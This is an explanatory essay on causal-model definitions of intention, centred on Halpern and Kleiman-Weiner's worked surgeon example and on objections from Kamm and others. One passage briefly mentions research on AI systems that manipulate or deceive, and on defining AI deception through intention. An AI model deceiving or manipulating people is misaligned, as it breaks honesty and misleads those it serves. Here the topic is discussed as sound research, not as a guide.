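# Intending to affect an outcome without intending the result: the risky operation and causal models of intention

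## The surgeon whose patient dies, and how a causal model describes the case

To intend something is to act in order to do it or bring it about. People also cause many things they do not intend, and both everyday morality and criminal law treat intended and unintended results differently. Since the mid-2010s, a few computer scientists and cognitive scientists have tried to express this difference mathematically using causal models, which are sets of equations for how an act and its circumstances together produce an outcome.

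One of the central cases in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) involves a doctor whose patient has malignant lung cancer. The doctor believes that only removing part of the lung can save the patient, but the operation may also kill him. The doctor operates, and the patient dies.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the surgeon intended to operate and to affect whether the patient lives, but did not intend the death. It is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing, but it is harder to find a formal rule that gives the same answers. On their account, the operation caused the death, and the surgeon chose to operate because of what the operation could do for the patient's chances. She therefore acted deliberately to affect the outcome that turned out badly, without intending the bad result.

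Here, a surgeon intends to affect whether a patient lives if the surgeon operates because doing so makes a difference to whether the patient lives. This leaves open which outcome the surgeon intends. The surgeon intends the death if the surgeon operates in order that the patient die. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a similar example of a robotic surgeon removing a brain tumour from a patient who has a low chance of surviving with surgery and none without it. They point out that someone can know that the robot intends to influence whether the patient lives without knowing which outcome it intends.

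### Why anyone wanted a definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted an account of moral responsibility, partly for use with driverless cars and other autonomous machines. They split responsibility into causation, blameworthiness and intention. They measure blameworthiness by how much more likely the act made the bad outcome than some alternative would have, and reduce it if the alternative was burdensome. By that measure, a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death. The measure doesn't reflect that she was trying to save the five, so intention has to be assessed separately.

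Criminal law also relies on intention. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the usual example in simplified form: someone who kills with direct intent commits murder, and someone who kills recklessly commits manslaughter. Yet British courts have long declined to tell juries what intent is. Lord Bridge advised judges to leave the matter to "the jury's good sense". *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) attributes this to a belief that jurors already share a concept of intent, and adopts a three-part account from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. On Duff's account, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This correctly implies that the surgeon did not intend her patient's death, since she wanted him to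 live. But a programmer would have to define "wants" and "because", which jurors understand from their own experience.

That matters when the agent is a machine. Ashton points out that the maker of an algorithm would want to be sure that it never intends to do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that a prosecutor might want to show that it did intend this. Many AI researchers have avoided the word "intention". Ward and colleagues mention one group who wrote only that a manipulative system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, and another who left the intention to deceive out of their definition of lying, arguing that intention has no clear definition for language models. Other researchers now rely on the concept. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition to separate deception from accidental misleading. *Where Intention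 Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades the responsibility of the people behind an AI system by the criminal-law levels of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. There is no agreed definition of intention behind this work. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recalls that a standard textbook on multiagent systems called the attempt to find one the road to hell, and describes a consensus definition as an open problem.

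### The surgery in variables and equations

A variable is a question about the world, and its values are the possible answers. Two variables are enough for the surgery. Let A stand for what the surgeon does, with A = 1 if she operates and A = 0 if she does not. Let O stand for what happens to the patient, with O = 1 if he lives and O = 0 if he dies. The values of a variable must exclude one another and between them cover every possibility, as McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, so that the variable always takes exactly one of them. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own labels are "dies" and "is cured", which strictly leaves out the patient who survives with the cancer. "Lives" closes the gap.)

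An equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Whether the patient lives, O, depends on the surgeon's act, A, and on factors outside the model, such as how far the tumour has spread and how well his heart tolerates the anaesthetic. If we combine those factors into one, U, the equation has the form O = f(A, U). A setting, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a context, assigns a value to every outside factor. Given the setting and the act, the equations determine everything else, so the outcome is uncertain only because the surgeon does not know which setting she is in.

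The equations are causal because of the rule for holding a variable fixed. One sets the variable to a chosen value from outside, whatever its usual causes, and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls this an intervention and notes that it can be thought of as a minor miracle. An intervention can change what depends on the variable, but never the variable's causes. Suppose the model had a third variable for whether the patient's family mourns, with an equation that makes mourning depend on O. If one set O to 1, the family would not mourn, but A, whether the surgeon operates, would stay the same. The definitions of intention all use interventions. One fixes some outcome and works out whether the agent would still have had a reason to act.

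The last ingredient is the surgeon's epistemic state, which consists of the settings she thinks possible, the probabilities she gives them, and her utilities, which are numbers for how good each complete outcome would be. If she is unsure how the operation works, she can spread her probabilities over several causal models as well as over settings. Her intentions depend on what she believes, even where she is wrong. Blame can depend instead on the probabilities someone ought to have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use those to judge a doctor who thinks a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read its warnings.

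### The case with numbers

This version of the case and its numbers were invented for this report. The surgeon thinks her patient belongs to one of four groups but cannot tell which. Each group is a setting, that is, a value of U.

| Group | Probability | If she operates | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 50% | lives | dies |
| Doomed | 20% | dies | dies |
| Harmed | 10% | dies | lives |
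| Always-survivor | 20% | lives | lives |

In the original story, the surgeon sees no hope without the operation. Here, 30% of patients would survive without it, and the operation kills a third of those. This change introduces the possibility that the operation kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, which is the hardest case for the claim that the surgeon did not intend the death.

The group names come from medical statistics, which routinely divides patients into the same four groups. *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (Li, Allore and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to a trial of safety sensors in older people's homes. It assumes that the harmed group is empty, which is plausible for fall alarms but would be clearly false for lung surgery. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* uses a made-up population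 much like the one above: 20% live either way, 40% live only with treatment, 20% live only without it, and 20% die either way. Survival is then 20% + 40% = 60% with treatment and 20% + 20% = 40% without it.

The same addition for the surgeon's patient gives a 70% chance of living if she operates (protected plus always-survivors) and 30% if she does not (harmed plus always-survivors). Let the patient's life be worth 100 to her and the operation cost 1, for the effort and expense. Then:

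- operating has expected utility 0.7 × 100 − 1 = 69;
- not operating has expected utility 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The surgeon operates, and the patient dies. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, she is not blameworthy for the death, because operating lowered its probability from 70% to 30%. By this measure she is less blameworthy than the bystander at the trolley switch, who made one man's death certain.

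After the patient dies, nobody can say for sure which group he was in. Statisticians studying many patients cannot observe the groups directly either, as *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) notes, because each patient either gets the treatment or goes without. But the patient's death means he was either doomed or harmed. Doomed patients are twice as common as harmed ones, so the chance that he would have lived without the operation is one in three.

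That affects the claim that the operation caused the death. The claim is plainly true in this model for a harmed patient. For a doomed patient, the variables A and O are too coarse to support it, because O is 0 whatever the surgeon does. Supporting it would require separate variables for dying on the operating table and dying of the cancer. The operation can then count as the cause of a death that would have happened anyway, much as a person whose stone breaks a window causes the breakage even if someone else was ready to throw.

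### Whether the surgeon intended to operate

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal first with the act itself. Their Definition 4.1 has three conditions, which Ashton, in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), restates in plain words: the agent performed the act, the agent could have performed a different one, and the act maximised the agent's utility. In symbols, an agent intended act a, in a causal model M with setting u, if

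1. A = a in (M, u);
2. A has at least two possible values;
3. for every alternative act a′, Σ Pr(M, u) × [utility(M, u, A←a) − utility(M, u, A←a′)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over all the models and settings that the agent thinks possible. Pr(M, u) is the probability she gives to each, and "A←a" means setting the act to a and letting the equations determine the rest. The third condition therefore requires that she expected to do at least as well with a, by her own standards, as with any other available act.

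The surgeon's sum has four terms. Operating gains her 99 with a protected patient (a life worth 100, minus 1 for the operation). It loses her 1 with a doomed patient or an always-survivor, and 101 with a harmed patient. Weighted by the probabilities, that is 49.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 10.1 = 39, which is the difference between 69 and 30. The sum is positive and she had a choice, so she intended to operate. The patient's death doesn't change this, because the sum depends only on what she believed and wanted before she operated.

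Under the second condition, people do not intend what they could not have avoided. An epileptic, for example, does not intend a seizure. Someone who obeys a gunman counts as intending what he did if the modeller includes the option of refusing and dying, but not otherwise. The third condition handles an old puzzle in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so agitated that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. Louis thought the pedestrian was a stranger and would have preferred not to hit him, so he did not intend to run him over.

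A case from the philosopher Donald Davidson is harder for the definition to handle. A climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip fails. Letting go may well have been the act with the highest utility for him, so the third condition doesn't prevent the definition from classing the slip as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that at the moment of slipping he had no alternative. That seems right, but it means that the modeller has to recognise the slip as an accident before applying the definition, which was supposed to distinguish accidents from intended acts.

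A second weakness is that the definition works only for agents who maximise expected utility. A smoker who lights a cigarette against her own better judgement surely means to light it, yet if her utilities favour abstaining, she fails the third condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that real people do not have complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule anyway. The problem does not affect the surgeon, who has a margin of 39.

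### Why the simple test names a variable and no value

For outcomes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the rough idea that an agent intends an outcome if she would not have acted had the act made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. This works well on many side effects. For example, the surgeon's operation uses up a box of gloves, but she would have operated even if it had no effect on the supply of gloves, so she did not intend to use them up.

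To test whether the surgeon intended the patient's survival, suppose the operation could not affect whether he lives. His chance of living would then be the same whatever she did, and operating would only lower her utility by 1, so she would not operate. In fact she did operate, so his survival passes the test, and she intended it.

Applying the simple test to his death means supposing that the operation cannot affect whether he dies. This is the same as supposing that it cannot affect whether he lives, since he does exactly one of the two. Operating would again lower her utility by 1 and bring no benefit, so she would again choose not to operate. The simple test therefore implies that she intended his death as well as his survival.

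The simple test for intention fails because it cuts the whole link between the operation and O, which removes the operation's influence on both of O's values at once. McDonald draws a parallel distinction for causation. Causal influence relates variables, while actual causation, the kind at issue when one asks what killed a particular patient, relates particular values. The simple test works at the level of influence. Even if O had three values, say death, survival in poor health and full recovery, the test would still count the surgeon as intending all three.

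The simple test also cannot distinguish a rescuer from a murderer. Suppose the patient has an heir, who bribes the hospital to cancel the operation so that the old man will die. The heir would not have paid if the cancellation could not affect whether the patient lived. The test correctly finds that the surgeon and the heir each acted because of the difference the act made to O, but it can establish nothing more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore build their definition in two steps, with a formal test for the variables that an agent intends to affect and a separate rule, based on the agent's utilities, for the value that she intends.

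## What it takes to intend to affect a variable

In Definition 4.4, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether an agent intends to affect a variable by checking whether she would still have a reason to act if she could get the same outcome without acting. Suppose the surgeon could leave her patient alone and he would fare exactly as he would have if she had operated. She would then gain nothing by operating, so her reason for operating must have been its effect on the patient.

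The simple test involves supposing that the operation could not affect whether the patient lives, but it doesn't specify what would happen to him instead. Definition 4.4 fills this gap by giving O, in each setting, the value it would have if she operated, while everything else goes as it would if she did not. So a protected patient lives with his tumour still in place, and a harmed patient dies without being cut open.

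In full, an agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing act a if there is a set O′, which contains O and perhaps other variables too, such that

- (a) Σ Pr(M, u) × utility(M, u, A←a) ≤ the maximum, over acts a′ in REF(a), of Σ Pr(M, u) × utility(M, u, A←a′, O′ as under a);
- (b) the inequality in (a) fails for every smaller set that one can make by dropping variables from O′.

The reference set, REF(a), contains the alternative acts with which one compares a. The smaller sets in (b) include the empty set, in which case one holds nothing fixed. The surgeon's only alternative is not to operate, so her case needs three columns.

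| Group | Probability | Operates | Does not operate, O held fixed | Does not operate, nothing held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 50% | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Doomed | 20% | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmed | 10% | −1 | 0 | 100 |
| Always-survivor | 20% | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected utility | | 69 | 70 | 30 |

The bottom row meets both conditions because 70 ≥ 69 > 30, so the surgeon intended to affect whether her patient lives. She operated for the difference between 30 and 70, even though operating itself subtracted 1.

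The "at least as good" in condition (a) matters when acting is no burden to the agent. If operating were no burden to the surgeon, operating would be worth 70, and not operating while O is held fixed would also be worth 70. If condition (a) required the alternative to be strictly better, it would imply that a surgeon who operates in this case does not intend to affect anything.

### Why the test uses expectations from before the act

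Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner weight each setting by the probability the agent gives it, because an uncertain act can turn out in several ways. This weighting still matters after the patient has died. Without it, the test would be run only on what happened, which leaves two settings, one where he was doomed and one where he was harmed. In both, operating is worth −1, and not operating, with his death held fixed, is worth 0. Condition (a) would then hold, which would seem to make the death her reason for operating, because she has no further use for the operation once his death is assured.

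Condition (b) blocks that conclusion but leads to another mistaken one, that the surgeon intended to affect nothing. With nothing held fixed, not operating is worth 0 for a doomed patient and 100 for a harmed one, and both are better than −1. The empty set therefore satisfies (a), so no larger set can be minimal.

She operated on the chance that her patient was protected, so either way the mistake is to look for her reason in settings where the operation was useless or worse. Only the table's row for a protected patient has its three numbers in the right order (100 ≥ 99 > 0). Ward and colleagues later built on this by limiting intentions to particular settings.

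Because the definition uses the agent's expectations, luck also doesn't affect whether the agent intended an outcome, just as it didn't affect whether the agent intended the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call intending an outcome prospective, since it depends only on the agent's state of mind before acting. Intending an act is partly retrospective, because the agent must have performed the act.

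### Acting for several reasons

The surgeon has one reason to operate. For agents with more than one, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. In the first version, Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. In the second, he wants them both dead, and each death is worth 50. Going to jail would cost him 200. The example gives no probability for jail, so suppose that he puts it at 10%. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 20 = 80 in both versions, and not planting it is worth the following:

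| Held fixed | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Whether Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Whether Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, holding Rufus's death fixed is enough to make the bomb pointless. Holding both deaths fixed would also make it pointless, but Sibella's death can be dropped from that set, so condition (b) excludes the set. Louis therefore does not intend to affect whether Sibella dies. Without this minimality requirement, any side effect, including the surgeon's box of gloves, could count as intended if it were grouped with a genuine reason.

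The second version shows why O′ may have to be larger than O. Guaranteeing either death alone does not raise the value of not planting the bomb to 80, but guaranteeing both does, so Louis intends to affect both. Under the simple test, neither death passes, because Louis would plant the bomb for the other death alone (50 − 20 is still positive). The test therefore wrongly implies that he did not intend to kill anyone.

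Small changes to the wording of condition (b) can change the result. Ashton restates it so that one checks only the smaller sets that contain the variable in question. For Sibella in the first version, the only such set is Sibella alone, which falls short of 80. The pair would then count as minimal, and Louis would intend to affect whether she dies after all. To exclude side effects, one has to check every smaller set, as in the original. This can take a lot of work, since 20 outcome variables form more than a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the general problem to be intractable, but point out that few outcomes usually matter to an agent's utility.

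Sometimes no single reason is enough to motivate an action. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but wouldn't donate for only one of these benefits. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 7 overall. If she could get benefits without donating, one would be worth 4 and two would be worth 8. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, but being on the mailing list does not.

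A reason to affect a variable can be too small for the agent to intend to affect it. Suppose the surgeon receives a fee for operating. If the fee is worth 2 to her, operating is worth 71. With the patient's outcome held fixed, not operating is worth only 70, so she would need the fee as well to give up the operation. She therefore intends to affect both. If the fee is worth 0.5, operating is worth 69.5, so holding the patient's outcome fixed is enough to make her give up the operation, and she does not intend to affect the fee. She intends to affect the fee only if it is worth more to her than the cost of operating, so that she would operate for the fee alone if the patient's outcome were already settled.

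In *Intention and Genocide*, the philosopher Frances Kamm (2025) gives a broader version of what philosophers call the Counterfactual Test. In her version, someone intended an outcome if its absence would have given them at least some reason not to act, even if other reasons would have outweighed it. This handles Louis's second version without supersets, and it counts the small fee as well as the large one. It seems closer to how people talk about mixed motives, but it is harder to apply because a reason that is always outweighed may never change what anyone does. Kamm suggests looking for such reasons in records of how a decision was made.

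### The reference set

When there are more than two options, the verdict depends on which ones are in the reference set. Earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and others compared the chosen act with every alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner abandoned that approach because of cases like the following.

Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each has overheads of 1, so they are worth 8 and 6 to him, and he chooses programme 1. Suppose the reference set contains both programme 2 and doing nothing. If the 5 schools are held fixed, programme 2 is worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is better than 8. If the 4 clinics are held fixed instead, programme 2 is worth only 5 and doing nothing 4. The schools alone are therefore a minimal set, and Daniel does not intend to affect the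 clinics, although he values each clinic as much as each school. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, that option is worth 5 with the schools held fixed, 4 with the clinics held fixed, and 9 with both held fixed. Only 9 is better than 8, so Daniel intends to affect both, which is the answer Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want.

The unwanted answer does correctly explain why Daniel chose programme 1 *rather than* programme 2, which would have supported more clinics. Another of their examples works the same way. A man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, or one that pays the same and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, his girlfriend's admiration 3 and his parents' happiness 2, and working costs him 1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7. Compared with not working at all, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, since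 staying at home would be worth at least 7 only if it brought him both. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

A larger reference set can even remove an intention. Suppose the surgeon could hand the patient over to an equally good colleague, and that this would also be worth 69 to her. With nothing held fixed, handing him over is as good as operating, so she counts as intending to affect nothing by operating herself. This is reasonable if we are asking why she operated rather than her colleague, but absurd if we are asking whether she was trying to affect her patient's survival.

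So the modeller can change the verdict without changing anything in the agent's mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the complaint that this allows ad hoc choices, and reply that there are principled reasons for a small reference set. Comparing an act with every alternative can take too much computation, and people often compare their act only with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects of them. This default cannot always be the whole reference set. If the surgeon had followed the default and left her patient alone, the set would have to include operating for her choice to be compared with anything.

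They would sometimes also include in the reference set the option that society regards as moral. In their example, someone can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, loses 10.5 if the shoes are ruined, and subtracts 1 for the effort of any rescue. He saves George, which is worth 9 to him, rather than Tom and Jim, which would be worth 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to affect only whether George lives. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends to affect the state of his shoes too, because that rescue would be worth 19 if the shoes stayed safe.

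Most people would agree that he was protecting his shoes. But his motives do not depend on other people's morals, so it is strange to reach this answer by adding an option because society approves of it. A better reason to add it is that he thought of it and rejected it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts the definition to situations with several agents, describes the reference set as the "alternative decisions under consideration". If that means under consideration by the agent, the modeller no longer chooses the set, and one could look for evidence of what it contains. This would still not give the preferred answer about Daniel, who presumably considered both programmes. In his case it seems more honest to state the comparison along with the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the model and that people may disagree about which model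 is right. This problem does not affect the verdict about the surgeon as long as she has only two options.

### Objections from philosophy and law

Definition 4.4 requires utilities for combinations of events that could never occur. Ashton gives the example of a man who blows up his own plane to collect the insurance. To test whether he intended to affect the payout, we need his utility for a world in which the insurer pays and the plane is intact. Ashton wonders whether a utility function that covers such a world already has causal information built into it. In the surgeon's case, the impossible world is one where a protected patient recovers without treatment, and it is easy to say how good she would find that. The problem is more serious when an outcome's value depends on how it came about. For example, it is hard to say how much a mountaineer would value standing on a summit without having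 climbed the mountain.

*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) objects to starting from the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. Following the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, Compagno would first establish people's aims from their behaviour and only then judge whether they acted rationally. Smokers, for example, smoke for pleasure and not for lung damage, because they would quit if cigarettes stopped giving pleasure but not if cigarettes stopped harming their lungs. The objection is right about people who act against their own better judgement. If a smoker lights up against hers, abstaining is already better for her with nothing held fixed, so Definition 4.4 implies that she intends to affect nothing by smoking, not even her own pleasure.

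Kamm's main objection is that someone can act *because* an effect will occur without acting *in order to* produce it. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, recounts her example of friends who throw a party to have fun. They would not throw it if they had to clean up alone, but they expect their guests to feel indebted and help. The friends would call off the party if it would not make the guests feel indebted, so the Counterfactual Test implies that they intend the guests to feel indebted. Kamm thinks they do not, and Liao finds this plausible in the party case.

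Definition 4.4 gives the same answer as Kamm. Let the fun be worth 10, a mess that nobody helps with −15, and the trouble of hosting −1. With the guests' help, the party is worth 9. If the guests felt indebted without any party, the hosts would gain nothing. If the hosts had the fun without the party, they would get 10 and have no mess to clean up. The fun is therefore a minimal set by itself, and the indebtedness is not part of it.

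Compagno quotes a remark of Anscombe's that helps explain the difference. One can contradict an intention in two ways, by telling someone that the result won't happen even if he acts, or that "it will happen whether you do P or not". The Counterfactual Test relies on the first kind of news and Definition 4.4 on the second. Either kind would stop the surgeon from operating. The hosts would cancel the party if they heard that their guests would not feel indebted, but not if they heard that the guests would feel indebted with or without it.

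Definition 4.4 does not escape Kamm's more recent example. An army bombs a military facility, knowing that civilians will die too. The community would quickly rebuild the facility if it were not grieving for them, and then there would be no point in bombing it. Kamm argues that the army acts because the deaths will occur, but does not intend them. Suppose that lasting destruction is worth 100 to the army and the bombing costs 10, so that bombing is worth 90. If the facility were destroyed without the bombing, nobody would die and the community would rebuild it, so the army would gain nothing. If the civilians died without the bombing, the facility would still be standing. Only with both held fixed does not bombing reach 100. The deaths therefore belong to a minimal set, and the army intends to affect whether the civilians die. (Any regret about the deaths lowers the figures but does not change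 this, as long as bombing remains worthwhile.)

This may not be a mistake, since the army's plan depends on the deaths. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) also separates intended effects from effects that merely motivate an act. It counts an effect as intended if the effect is the agent's end or a step the agent believes will lead to that end. By that standard, the deaths look intended if the army's end is lasting destruction, but unintended if it is only to destroy the facility.

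Kamm proposes a further test. The army did not intend the civilians' deaths if it would do nothing extra to kill them should they unexpectedly survive, even if doing so were easy, safe and undetectable. Liao had already objected to an earlier version of this idea with the case of someone at a party who passes his mortal enemy a tray of nuts, knowing that the enemy is fatally allergic to them, but who would not try again if the enemy declined. This person surely intends to kill his enemy. Kamm's newer wording is harder to refute in this way, because it would be odd for a would-be killer to turn down an effortless and risk-free second chance. Still, someone who intended to kill might lose his nerve after a first attempt and refuse even that chance.

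### The surgeon and the heir

None of these objections changes the verdict that the surgeon intended to affect whether her patient lives. But the verdict is the same whether the patient lives or dies and, as with the simple test, it is the same for the heir who pays to have the operation cancelled. If the patient's death is worth 100 to the heir and the bribe costs 1, cancelling the operation is worth 69, because the patient has a 70% chance of dying without it. Letting the operation go ahead is worth 30, or 70 if O is held at the values it would have had after a cancellation. These three numbers are the same as the surgeon's, and so is the variable the heir intends to affect.

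Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition of intending a value, anyone who intends to affect a variable also intends at least one of its values in at least one setting. By that definition, the surgeon and the heir each intend a value of O, and the difference between them is how good each value would be for them.

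## Picking out the intended value: the best-possible-outcome rule

To tell the surgeon and the heir apart, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a simple rule: of the values that the act might produce, the agent intends the one she would like best. In full, their Definition 4.8 says that an agent intends to bring about O = o by doing act a if

- (a) she intends to affect O by doing a, in the sense of Definition 4.4;
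- (b) she thinks it possible that doing a would lead to O = o;
- (c) for every value o* that she thinks a could lead to, Σ Pr(M, u) × utility(M, u, O←o) ≥ Σ Pr(M, u) × utility(M, u, O←o*).

To apply clause (c), we calculate the expected utility with O held at the value o in every setting, even those where the act would have produced a different value. We then do the same for each alternative value.

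The surgeon satisfies clause (a), and both values satisfy clause (b), since either could follow from operating. The operation is worth 99 to her if the patient lives in all four groups and −1 if he dies in all four, so she intends his life and not his death. For the heir, the two numbers are reversed, so the heir intends the patient's death.

Clause (c) does not depend on how likely a value is. Its probabilities are those of the settings, and one imposes the value on every setting. If the patient had only a 5% chance of living, the surgeon would still intend for him to live, provided that operating was still worthwhile. Criminal law treats unlikely outcomes similarly. Ashton cites an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits, he intended to shoot his victim, because otherwise people could attempt unlikely crimes with impunity.

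### The wording of clause (c)

In the full version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper, the inequality in clause (c) has the same expression on both sides, so, read literally, it is true of any value of O. The surgeon would then intend the death too, because it was possible. The repeated expression must be a misprint, since the explanation that follows describes o as the value with the highest expected utility, and the shorter conference version (Definition 4.6) has o* on the right-hand side. Ashton's restatement also compares two different values.

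Neither version specifies what the agent does in the imagined worlds where O is held fixed, which is a smaller gap. It doesn't change the answer for the surgeon, who compares 99 with −1 if she operates in those worlds and 100 with 0 if she doesn't. But suppose a football coach bets against his own team and fields a weak side. He wants to lose only because of the bet, and in worlds where he hasn't bet, he would rather win. To get the right answer, we have to keep his actual conduct fixed while varying the result. Ward and colleagues do this in their restated definition by holding the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses its acts) fixed on both sides.

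### Three outcomes instead of two

The rule looks less convincing when survival can be better or worse. Suppose that the surgeon distinguishes three outcomes of the operation:

| Outcome | Probability | Worth to the surgeon | After the cost of operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 30% | 0 | −1 |
| Life with reduced lung function | 65% | 80 | 79 |
| Full health | 5% | 100 | 99 |

Operating is worth 52 + 5 − 1 = 56. Not operating is still worth at most 30, but it would be worth 57 if the patient's outcome were held fixed, so she intends to affect the outcome. Clause (c) then picks out only full health, which is worth 99.

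But full health has little to do with why she operates. If the 5% of patients who reach full health died instead, operating would still be worth 51, and she would still do it. If full health were the only good outcome possible, operating would be worth 4, and she would not operate. Life with reduced lung function provides 52 of the 57 units of benefit, yet according to Definition 4.8 she does not intend it.

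The verdict is also unstable. If full health were impossible, reduced lung function would be the best possible value, and she would intend it. Clause (b) requires only that a value be possible, so a one-in-a-million chance of full health is enough to reverse the verdict. After reading about a single full recovery, a surgeon could stop intending the outcome she has told her patient to expect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise part of the problem. They think their definition fits the ordinary use of "intends" when an act's result is certain or nearly so, but that "hopes" is often the better word when the result is less certain. They would say that a doctor who sees a 30% chance of complete remission hopes to cure his patient. They add that it may make sense for hopes to include "all reasonably good outcomes", since the doctor might also be happy with a ten-year remission. Ashton calls the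 requirement that an intended outcome be the best possible one "quite extreme in some situations".

Changing the verb does not help with reduced lung function, which the rule would still leave out. Including all reasonably good outcomes would help, but this requires a cutoff for how good an outcome must be. One could count every outcome that is better than what the agent expected from not acting. For the surgeon, the expected utility of not operating is 30 at most, so both kinds of survival would count and death would not. But suppose a patient is certain to die without an operation and might survive it in a permanent coma, which the surgeon values at 5. That is better than not operating, even after subtracting the disutility of the operation, so she would count as intending the coma. Most surgeons would reject that description. A stricter cutoff might avoid it, but her probabilities and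 utilities do not determine where to put one.

### The earlier rule: utility times probability

An earlier definition did take the chance of each outcome into account. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) defines intention using influence diagrams, which are networks much like causal models, with separate nodes for the agent's decisions, states of the world and sources of utility. The 2015 rule starts from a complete outcome, with a value for every node, and then identifies which parts of it the agent intended, whereas Definition 4.8 starts from the variables and then picks a value.

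The first step is to find the "best foreseen outcome", F. For each complete outcome ζ that could follow from the agent's best policy, one multiplies its utility by its probability, and F is the outcome with the highest product:

F = arg max U(ζ) × P(ζ | best policy).

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a single outcome because efficient planning algorithms similarly plan for likely states and make a new plan if something else happens.

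The second step is to remove nodes from the diagram. An intention is a smallest set of nodes, with the values they have in F, whose removal would change the agent's best policy. When the bystander diverts the trolley in F, five people live, which is worth 5, and one dies, which is worth −1. Removing the nodes for the five would leave her no reason to touch the switch, so she intends to save them. She would still divert the trolley if the nodes for the one were removed, so she does not intend to kill that person.

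For the surgery with three outcomes, the products are 0.65 × 79 = 51.35 for reduced lung function, 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 for full health and 0.3 × −1 = −0.3 for death. The foreseen outcome is life with reduced lung function. If the patient's outcome is removed from the diagram, only the disutility of operating is left and the surgeon would not operate, so she intends him to live with reduced lung function. This is closer to her actual reason for operating than full health is, but the rule now leaves full health out.

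Unfortunately, the product depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every utility leaves all of an agent's choices as they were, just as measuring temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius leaves the weather as it was. But it can change which product is largest. Take a riskier operation, which gives the patient a 30% chance of living when he would have none without it, and ignore the small cost of operating for the moment. If his life is worth 100 and his death 0, the products are

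- life: 0.3 × 100 = 30;
- death: 0.7 × 0 = 0.

The foreseen outcome is life. Now add 900 to both utilities:

- life: 0.3 × 1000 = 300;
- death: 0.7 × 900 = 630.

The foreseen outcome is now death, and the second step does not correct this. Removing the patient's outcome still removes the surgeon's only reason to operate, so she counts as intending its foreseen value. The rule therefore implies that she intended to kill him, even though she has the same preferences as before and would make the same decisions.

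Negative utilities can have even stranger effects. Suppose that an operation has a 90% chance of success, and that life has utility −100 and death −200. The products of probability and utility are −90 for life and −20 for death, so the foreseen outcome is death, although it is the worse and less likely outcome. Definition 4.8 avoids these problems because adding a constant to every utility adds the same amount to both sides of clause (c).

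Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that the 2015 definition gives the same results as theirs in the standard examples, but those examples would not reveal the fault. In a trolley case, for instance, diverting the trolley has one certain outcome, so the product is not needed to choose between outcomes.

It is also unclear whether Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues meant the product to be the rule. They describe foreseen outcomes in the text as "the most likely outcome of the agent's policy". In the caption to a diagram, they write that each node takes "the best value possible" and, two sentences later, "its most likely value". These are different rules, and for a risky operation they often disagree:

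| Case | Best possible | Most likely | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of life | Life | Life | Life |
| 30% chance of life, utilities 100 and 0 | Life | Death | Life |
| 30% chance of life, utilities 1000 and 900 | Life | Death | Death |
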